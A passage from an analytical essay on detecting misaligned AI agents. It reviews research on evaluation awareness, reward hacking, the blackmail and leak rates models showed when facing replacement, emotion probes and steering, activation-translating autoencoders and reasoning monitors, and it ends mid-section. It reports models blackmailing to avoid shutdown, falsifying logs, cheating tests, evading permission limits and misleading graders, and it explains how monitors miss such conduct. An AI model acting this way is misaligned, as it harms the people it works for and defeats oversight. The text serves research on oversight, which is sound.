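AuditBench gives a reason to be careful about generalizing from planted faults. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behavior in two ways, training some models on documents that described it and others on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in more than 80 percent of attempts on models trained on documents. The same tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confession. If the way a behavior is planted affects detection that much, a fault that nobody planted could be easier or harder to find than either kind of planted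 fault.

Later research has caught some misalignment that researchers did less to induce. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to sabotage work and feign good behavior without being trained to do either. Safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it remained misaligned in agentic tasks. Like a sleeper agent's, its bad behavior depended on the situation. But the condition was a whole kind of work rather than a secret date, so a tester who tried agentic tasks would have met it.

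Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied OpenAI's o3 model at a stage before any safety training. Nobody had planted a goal in it. In a scenario with a built-in push toward falsifying a log, the model did so in 95.2 percent of runs, without adopting an evil persona. Its written reasoning did not make clear why it misbehaved. The misalignment was not dormant, since the first set of staged tests revealed it.

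Neither natural example is evidence that dormant faults are rare. Researchers found both because the misconduct was visible in tests, much as the known histories of spies come from the ones who were caught.

### What 3,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials and the model never misbehaves. If it misbehaves with probability p in each trial, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

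p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

If a model completes about 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. For any large number of clean trials, the limit is roughly three divided by that number. A rate of 0.1 percent would still mean 1,000 failures in a million tasks, so a busy agency could have several a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

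Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by staging temptations. If only one real task in 1,000 gives the agent a chance to do serious harm, but every test trial does, then an upper limit of 0.1 percent per chance means at most one failure per million real tasks. A background investigator has nothing comparable, since most applicants have never had the chance to betray a secret and their good records mostly cover days without temptation.

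Repeating a scenario may add little information, however. If the 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and misconduct depends on the scenario rather than on chance, the developer has only 30 independent results. Those results leave open the possibility that 9.5 percent of all such scenarios would set off misconduct. The developer can easily repeat a scenario with copies of a model, but people still have to think of different temptations.

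All these limits assume that the model treats a staged temptation as it would treat a real one.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* with 746 records of conversations and agent work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked, in several ways, whether it came from a test or from real use.

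They scored the answers by the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and always rating the test higher would score 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families they compared. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

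The exact scores depend on the method. Li and colleagues found that the same questions could draw good answers from one model and near-random answers from another. The style of the model that generated the real-use records also affected the results enough to change the ranking. A model that can identify a test when asked may never do so unprompted while it works.

Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether models consider that they are being tested and whether this changes what they do. In their 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained o3 to reason from written rules against covert action. Its rate of covert actions in staged tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the scenario looked like a test of alignment. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized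 Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the rate of covert actions changed when the researchers added or removed such reasoning. Covert actions were less common when the model's reasoning identified the test, so the drop from 13 to 0.4 percent was partly due to the model recognizing that it was being tested.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya later traced this awareness of being tested back through o3's training. While the model was learning to solve difficult problems, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Nobody had trained it on alignment tests during that stage. The ability to recognize these tests seems to develop alongside a general skill at working out what a task rewards, which developers want for other reasons.

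By the time OpenAI released o3, falsification in the log scenario had dropped from 95.2 percent to 0.7 percent, and reasoning about graders and oversight had dropped from 54.9 percent to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about the grader.

The companies' 2026 system cards report that the problem is growing. Anthropic wrote in June that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests and did not always put it into words. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined internal activity as well as text and found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares this with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent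 for Opus 5. OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

Measurements can disagree even within one company. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about being tested more often than recent models had, but its Petri audits suggested the opposite. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that Anthropic seemed confident the Petri result was wrong.

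cheema's complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card is that Anthropic reports how often awareness mattered but hardly estimates what difference it made. A model that becomes more careful in 43 percent of audits would be far more worrying than one that becomes less careful, or that changes only its tone. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader cannot correct the test results.

### Awareness does not always improve behavior

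A model sometimes behaves better when it knows that people are watching. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions also stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior, it cheated in 7 percent. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

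The same tester found almost no cheating by Fable 5.2 in most of a larger set of traps. But the model did cheat in an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws and no deliberate trap. If that pattern holds, a developer who tested only with traps would conclude that the new model was much more honest than it is.

OpenAI found the opposite in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in comparable situations from real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings, and the real situations came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. They mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones.

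The model's success depended on its guess about the purpose of the test. It succeeded in 61.3 percent of the runs in which it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. When it guessed that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in the text, it succeeded in only 22.8 percent of runs, presumably because it treated the warning as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose greatly raised its success rate and telling it the wrong one greatly lowered it.

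This result is limited because it covers only six models and the tests only approximately match real cases. It still undermines the simple picture of a model that behaves well for the examiner and misbehaves afterwards, because these tests made the models look worse than they were. That should give an agency little comfort, since an agent whose respect for a warning depends on what it thinks a grader wants may also misread a real warning.

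Other research finds little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments on openly available reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about being tested barely changed the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities, which would explain why the studies disagree. A high score on *EvalDetectBench* means a model could treat tests differently, but testers have to check separately whether it does.

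Suspicion that a model recognizes a test can be enough to stop an audit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. That was the right decision, but it left the developer without the independent opinion it had requested.

### Correcting for recognition

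Developers can try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested by adjusting the internal activity associated with it while the test runs. Researchers checked this method on a model they had trained to behave differently under test, so they knew what result to expect if it worked. After the adjustment, the model behaved in the test as it did with real users. When Anthropic tried the same thing on Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned actions became more common in some staged scenarios, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). The original tests had understated how often the model would take such actions in those scenarios.

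Only someone with access to the model's internals can do this. The effects also differ in size and direction between models. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. A developer might remove the recognition only partly, or also disturb something else.

A simpler remedy is to make the test more like the model's actual work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, stopped each one after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply.

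Williams and colleagues then asked GPT-5.2 to separate tests from real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of traditional tests as tests, often from obvious features such as exam-style questions, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The replayed conversations came close to real use, with rates within a factor of 2.6 on this and two other measures of awareness.

Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files, networks and other people's systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the systems' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a store of past responses and read-only access to some services. A model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the imitation 11.6 percent of the time at first and 49.5 percent of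 the time with all these aids, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

OpenAI warns that a test setting that looks real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next, and that a single inconsistent tool response may be enough to reveal the test. Ivanov claims to have built alignment tests that models could not distinguish from real use, but he is reporting on his own tests, and the result still has to be checked on newer models.

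Tests can be useful even if a model recognizes some of them. In the worst case, the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and otherwise does what it would do at work. After 3,000 trials without misbehavior, only the trials it did not recognize as tests are evidence of its behavior at work.

| Tests the model recognizes | Trials that count | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
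| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

If a model faced 3,000 tests and would misuse 5 percent of the opportunities it thought were real, it would have about a 79 percent chance of failing at least one test even if it recognized 99 percent of them. If it recognized only 90 percent, it would almost certainly fail at least one. A single clear failure is enough to reject every instance of the model. Nobody will run 3,000 stings on a human spy, so a spy who recognizes 99 percent of stings has a good chance of finishing her career undetected.

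The reply works well against a model that misbehaves fairly often but poorly against one that rarely does. A model that would misuse one opportunity in 1,000 has only about a 3 percent chance of failing at least once in 30 trials. If the model recognizes every test of a certain kind, as GPT-5.2 nearly did with traditional tests, the developer learns nothing from running more of them. The developer learns more from a few hundred realistic trials than from another 100,000 obvious ones.

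### How well tests have predicted later conduct

Replaying conversations also gives the developer a forecast it can check. Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misconduct in ChatGPT, such as deceiving a user about its use of tools. They finalized the predictions before looking at results from real use, although the method included an improvement made after the model's release.

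Across GPT-5.4 and earlier releases, when the rate of a kind of misconduct changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84 percent of cases. For banned content, where a comparison with OpenAI's collection of deliberately difficult prompts was possible, the replays were right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent, little better than chance. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

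The largest error was for a behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error to differences between their test setup and the live product. They estimate that if the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

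A much cruder method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it, did about as well overall as the replays. A predecessor's record is therefore more useful than an unrelated model's, even though the weights are new. But the cruder method worked because most rates hardly changed. Where they changed by at least half, the replays predicted better in 8 of 11 cases. An agency deciding whether to accept an update mostly needs to know what has changed.

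Nobody has comparable figures for serious sabotage, which is too rare in real use for anyone to compare forecasts with outcomes. Anthropic changed its own assessment in 2026 without such a comparison. In July, it described the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low. In September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from the newer Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as low rather than very low, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Incidents that nobody had staged as a test of loyalty changed an assessment that the planned alignment tests had supported.

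Replays have the same difficulty with rare events. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is under 10 percent. They suggest choosing conversations where trouble is more likely, then correcting the estimate for that choice. Replays also cannot include tools or powers that the earlier model never had.

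The accuracy of the forecast depends on having the right records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An agency that runs models on a classified network has logs of exactly the work that the next model will do, and the developer may have no right to see them. The agency can replay that work itself before every update if it has kept the logs and the files as they stood at the time, and has someone cleared to read the results.

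## Experiments on pressure, long tasks and internal signals as warning signs

Staged tests show what a model does when it meets a temptation, but employers want a warning before that point. In people, they look for the stressors and grievances that recur in the case histories. A model has no marital or money problems, but a tester can put it under pressure by telling it that it will soon be replaced. Such pressure is useful as a warning sign only if it makes misconduct more likely and can be detected before the harm occurs. Experiments support the first condition much better than the second.

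### The email agent facing replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models from several developers by having them oversee email at fictional companies. Each model played an agent called Alex, which could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. In the blackmail scenario, the emails showed that the company would replace Alex later that day and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the espionage scenario, Alex worked for a military contractor, and someone claiming to represent a rival company asked it for confidential blueprints.

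The researchers applied two pressures, separately and together: the threat of replacement and a goal conflict. In the goal conflict, Alex had instructions to serve American interests while the company's new leadership was adopting a more global outlook. The researchers ran each version 100 times with each model. The table shows the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Blackmail, both pressures | Blackmail, replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
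|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When neither pressure was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. A model with 100 clean runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3 percent, but chance cannot explain the gap between that and 96 percent.

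Notice of replacement is the nearest equivalent of dismissal, which set off many of the human sabotage cases. It was enough on its own to make Claude Opus 4 leak the blueprints. It had no effect on GPT-4.1, but that model leaked them in 99 percent of runs when its instructions clashed with the company's plans, which looks more like divided loyalty than stress. The pressures can also add up. Opus 4 leaked in 57 percent of runs with the goal conflict alone and in 96 percent when it also faced replacement.

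How often the model leaked also depended on the content of its goal. The researchers gave Opus 4 eight different goals, each at odds with the company's agenda. Its leak rate ranged from 84 percent, when its instructions put individual autonomy first, to 2 percent, when they put ethical principles first.

None of these rates is an estimate of what the models would do in a real office. The researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave more often, and they closed off honest alternatives, for instance by making the board unreachable. Anthropic found that models preferred ethical options when they had them, and at the time it knew of no case of this misbehavior outside the laboratory. But the artificial setting may also have lowered the rates. When the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55.1 percent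 of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test.

Anthropic compares the behavior to that of a previously trusted coworker who suddenly begins to work against the company. The misalignment was already dormant in the model's weights, although the change would look sudden in a log. A manager who had watched Alex sort routine mail for a year would have learned little about the misalignment.

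The pressure was visible because it came from the company. An agency likewise knows when it plans to replace a model or change its mission. It can cut the model's permissions before the news reaches the model's inbox, as a careful employer closes an employee's account before telling him he has lost his job. Written prohibitions are a poor substitute. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent, but its leak rate fell only from 96 to 75 percent.

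### Why later models stopped blackmailing

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes of such behavior. Safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have produced it as a side effect, or safety training might have had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible, an explanation that has little to do with anything resembling hurt. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of chat conversations in which the model used no tools. When the model became an agent with an email account, it fell back on patterns from the text it first learned from. It treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and in many such stories the AI turns on its makers.

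Two experiments support this account. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the agent in the story had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied to the Claude character and not to the whole model. In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave well, and its misconduct fell even though the stories were not about blackmail. Later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks for rewards, did not undo such improvements, which counts against the two rival explanations.

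Under this account, a model's response to a threat comes from a learned expectation about how such scenes go. A developer can change that response by changing the training data, but an employer has no comparable way to change an employee's resentment.

The experiments also show that training examples reduce misconduct much more when they include reasons. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined a very similar temptation, and its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also gave the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A set of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as a set of staged temptations 28 times as large.

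The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. How informative a zero is depends on how the developer achieved it. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it.

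Anthropic kept the test out of training for later models, which makes their scores of zero more informative. But the scenario has been public since 2025, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided that problem in their experiments by using models whose initial training predated the publication. An agency that finds a score of zero in a system card should ask what data the developer trained the model on and when.

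### Turning pressure up from the inside

Rewording emails is an imprecise way to vary pressure, because each change in wording also changes other things. Researchers can also directly change a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes each word or piece of a word. Unlike the model's weights, activations vary with the input.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. To build one, a researcher collects examples of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest answers, and records the activations that each produces. A fitting procedure then finds a list of multipliers, w, that separates the two groups as well as possible. For a new activation a, the probe computes

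score = w·a + b

where b is a constant, and it raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The list w can be pictured as a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

In steering, researchers add a multiple of the same direction, w, to the activations while the model works and observe whether its behavior changes. Steering can show that a pattern influences some behavior, whereas a probe alone shows only a correlation.

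Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. To find them, researchers had the model write short stories about characters who experienced each emotion, fed the stories back in, and recorded the typical activations. They tested the directions on a large collection of other documents, where each responded most strongly to passages about its own emotion. They also wrote messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, varying only the dose. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" signal rose and the "calm" signal fell.

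They then returned to the blackmail scenario with an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, which blackmailed in 22 percent of runs across a set of similar cases. The "desperate" signal spiked as the model wrote about having only seven minutes left and decided to threaten the executive. Blackmail increased when they steered the model towards "desperate" and decreased when they steered it towards "calm".

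For other directions, more distress did not always mean more danger. A moderate push towards "anger" increased blackmail, but under a strong push the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" signal also increased blackmail, so an agency that tried to make its AI agents less anxious might remove a restraint.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The "desperate" signal started low, rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a cheat, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. Steering the model towards "desperate" increased cheating, sometimes while its written reasoning remained composed and methodical. Steering it away from "calm" increased cheating about as much but filled the text with capital letters and exclamations, so a supervisor who judged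 by tone would have caught the cheating only in this second case.

None of this shows that a model feels stress, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it does. "Desperate" is a label for a pattern the researchers extracted from stories about desperate characters. For monitoring, it is enough that researchers can measure the pattern and that changing it changes the model's behavior.

### Change within a long task

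Unlike human grievances, which can grow for years, the emotion signals do not seem to last. Anthropic describes them as mainly local, meaning they reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write. While the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and in the blackmail test the "desperate" signal returned to normal once Alex resumed sending ordinary emails.

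Since a model's weights do not change in ordinary use, anything like a lasting grudge would have to be stored in text, such as the notes an agent keeps between sessions. The agency could search those notes for complaints about supervisors or plans to get around a rule, which is much easier than learning what an employee says at home.

Within a single long task, text does accumulate, and the model's state can drift. In the case of the failing programmer, the signal climbed from one attempt to the next. It also rose deep into a coding session when the model noticed that it was using up the amount of text it could process. A baseline helps here because the start of the task provides a calm period for comparison. This works even for a model that is always misaligned, as long as its misconduct depends on pressure that builds during the task. Detecting the slower drift that Chu describes requires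 a baseline recorded over many tasks.

Even then, the timing of the signal causes difficulties. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) discusses a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" signal rose while the model made genuine attempts, dropped when it settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when the trick looked doubtful. Signals for hope and satisfaction then replaced it as the model confidently presented a wrong proof.

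A monitor that tracked only the current level would have raised an alarm during the honest work and stopped just as the model submitted the bad result. A better monitor would record the peak level and send the finished work to a person for checking. Many of those checks would find nothing wrong, because a model can be stuck on a hard problem and then solve it honestly.

### When the dangerous state is not distress

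Peiris thinks that emotion signals may be the wrong thing to watch. In her account, a model's activations represent the kind of situation it is in, including how few options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. People describe situations with few good options in the language of desperation, so a direction built from stories about desperate people will also respond to those situations. It would then miss any dangerous situation that people do not usually describe in emotional terms.

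Results from Mythos Preview give this some support. During agent tasks, steering the model towards pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it towards unpleasant ones made them rarer, so an alarm set for distress would have tracked the wrong emotions. Steering towards "perfectionist", a personality trait rather than an emotion, had the same restraining effect as "paranoia". Peiris argues that both put the model into a careful, risk-aware context.

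The system card also describes two episodes of concealment. In one, the model got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In the other, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic's researchers examined both episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features that people can label, and found that features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active. The card does not report the results for the emotion directions.

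Peiris proposes running them on the same episodes. If they stay flat while the concealment features are active, an agency that monitored emotions would miss some of the most worrying conduct in the card. She notes that Anthropic may already have the answer.

She takes the cheating model's composed tone as a sign that desperation did not cause the cheating. This argument is weak, because something can drive what a model does without affecting how it writes. Even without that argument, she is right that nobody should rely on emotion signals to detect concealment until someone has tested whether they can.

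### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only what its builder chose to look for. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which Graves described as a partial translation of internal activity, don't require that choice in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build one from copies of the model under study.

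The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original, on the theory that a description from which the numbers can be rebuilt must contain much of what they encode. The researchers measure success as the share of variation explained:

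share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 means the pair does no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoders in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8. The reward doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary text summaries to keep the descriptions legible.

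In the best-known result, Mythos Preview was told during a training task not to use macros, which are shortcuts that run a stored set of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations presented the false line as a way to mislead a presumed grader, but the model wrote nothing about a grader or about misleading one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes the episode as Claude thinking about how to avoid detection.

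The macro and the false statement were both in the script, so the misconduct could be found without an internal signal. The descriptions add evidence that the false statement was deliberate. That matters to an adjudicator, who treats a lie more seriously than a mistake, but it is not an early warning.

The descriptions seem to give advance warning in some cases but not others. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it. In another test, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning that the tool disagreed. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only as the model gave its answer, so a monitor would have had no advance notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues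 concluded from this timing that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

### How accurate the translations are

Nobody can directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method indirectly, using the belief that a conversation is a test. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and rewrote test questions to sound more natural, each of which should make the belief stronger or weaker. The measurements moved in the expected direction each time, although some of the differences from rewriting were small enough to be noise.

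For each conversation, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in the model's response and flagged the conversation if an automatic grader judged that any of them referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers in 97 percent of 186 cases.

| Material | Conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
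| Ordinary internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Ordinary chat | Under 1% |

The 4 percent figure comes from 2 sessions out of 50, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Both flagged sessions were about designing tests, so the descriptions reflected the subject of the conversation rather than a suspicion. A security team's routine discussions of sabotage could set off a sabotage alarm in the same way. At 4 percent, an agency with 10,000 agent sessions a day would have 400 false alarms a day to investigate.

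On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer conversations than simply reading the model's text did, because it checked only 50 random points out of several thousand and often missed the passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test.

A harder trial used a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden motive, like the model in the earlier audit by four human teams. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor with the new tool but no access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Without the tool, the auditor succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. The new tool improved detection, but the auditor still failed in at least 85 percent of attempts on a model with a known fault.

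A model processes text in a long series of layers, and success also depended on which layer the researchers read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations just before the midpoint, where earlier research on the same kind of model had located the motive. When they read activations two thirds of the way through, the descriptions included some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier research to show which layer to read.

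The descriptions also contain false details. One described a text as quoting a particular historical source, but the text was about Korean historical records in general and did not mention that source. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes or recurred at several neighboring points. The researchers could check these claims against the text, but they cannot check claims about the model's intentions that way, so they look for support from other methods before trusting them.

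For now, the method suits investigating a suspicious episode better than continuous monitoring because it takes so much computation. Describing each activation takes about 500 pieces of text, so describing 50 points in one conversation takes about 25,000. The researchers consider it impractical to read every point in anything longer than about 10,000 pieces. A probe could run all the time because it needs only one multiplication and sum per activation.

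### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning is the easiest signal to obtain. In *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers asked models to deliberate, and the written reasoning was often explicit. In one run, GPT-4.5 described the executive's personal situation as leverage and called using it "the best strategic move". Anthropic reports that other models wrote that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway.

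Reasoning like this comes only moments before the act, but software that reads it before releasing the email could still stop the blackmail. That makes the reasoning a true precursor, which few human insiders provide. It also needs no baseline, because a written plan to blackmail someone is alarming even without a record of earlier behavior.

Reading a model's reasoning fails as a check when the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but added a line to its instructions saying that even numbers earned a reward. Without that line, the model always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the reward did appear in descriptions of the model's activations. The researchers then edited those descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty,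 and steered the model using the difference between the original and edited versions. It gave odd numbers much more often. The result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt altered it and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. Still, the experiment shows that an incentive can change a model's answer without appearing in the text it writes.

Training may also make written reasoning less informative. By its release, OpenAI's o3 had nearly stopped mentioning graders in its reasoning, but the researchers could not tell whether its motives had also changed. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would show an improvement whether or not they had.

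Similarly, Anthropic argues that training a model to suppress emotional language may leave the underlying pattern in place and teach the model to hide things. A developer that penalizes every worrying sentence in a model's reasoning could therefore end up with reasoning that looks harmless and gives no warning. It is safer to monitor the reasoning without training on it.

### Calibration without a loyal period

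Internal signals seem useful for detecting a model that has always been misaligned, and so has no loyal period to serve as a baseline. A probe doesn't need that baseline because it compares the model's activations with a pattern. If the model represented its misconduct as deception, a deception probe could respond in the first minute of work.

But to set the threshold, a developer needs to know how often the probe raises false alarms, and measuring that requires records of innocent behavior. Activations differ from one model to another, so the records should come from the model itself, and if that model has always been misaligned, its ordinary work may not be innocent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem because they were measuring suspicion of being tested, and they knew that real users were not testing the model. No agency has a similar set of work that it knows to be free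 of misalignment. If an agency sets the threshold so that ordinary work rarely triggers an alarm, the probe may miss steady misconduct, which is also the problem with a behavioral baseline.

To measure how often the probe misses misaligned models, the developer also needs models known to be misaligned. It has only those that researchers corrupted on purpose and those that someone caught. If a probe detects all of ten such models, its true detection rate could still be as low as 0.05^(1/10), or about 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so it might miss about one misaligned model in four. This estimate holds only if undiscovered misaligned models resemble the ten tested.

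Some misaligned models probably aren't hiding anything. Chu argues that the most dangerous human insiders are people who have sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals, and that misaligned agents can be like them. A probe for deception would not detect such a model. People could find its errors only by comparing its work with what the organization wanted.

Natural language autoencoders need fewer examples than probes, because they learn to describe activations without labels for good and bad conduct. A reader still has to recognize when a description points to misconduct, and the only measured success rate on a misaligned model comes from a single planted motive. The verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, also starts as a copy of the model being examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may report honestly even when the original model would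 not, because its training rewards complete descriptions. They also accept that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger of a planted fault.

Better examples would help more than a better classifier. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 that blackmailed in 22 percent of runs is a nearly ideal source, because the same weights produced runs with and without blackmail in the same scenarios. A probe trained to separate those runs cannot succeed merely by detecting the situation, which Peiris suspects is what the emotion directions do. Models that never blackmail in the test provide no examples of it, so developers should keep the older versions and the activations from every confirmed incident.

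## Deployed agents: what behavioral monitoring has caught and missed

Organizations already use agents, and they mostly monitor them the way they monitor staff, by searching logs for unusual behavior. Several incidents at AI developers in 2026 show how well people notice when agents misbehave.

### Monitoring people in practice

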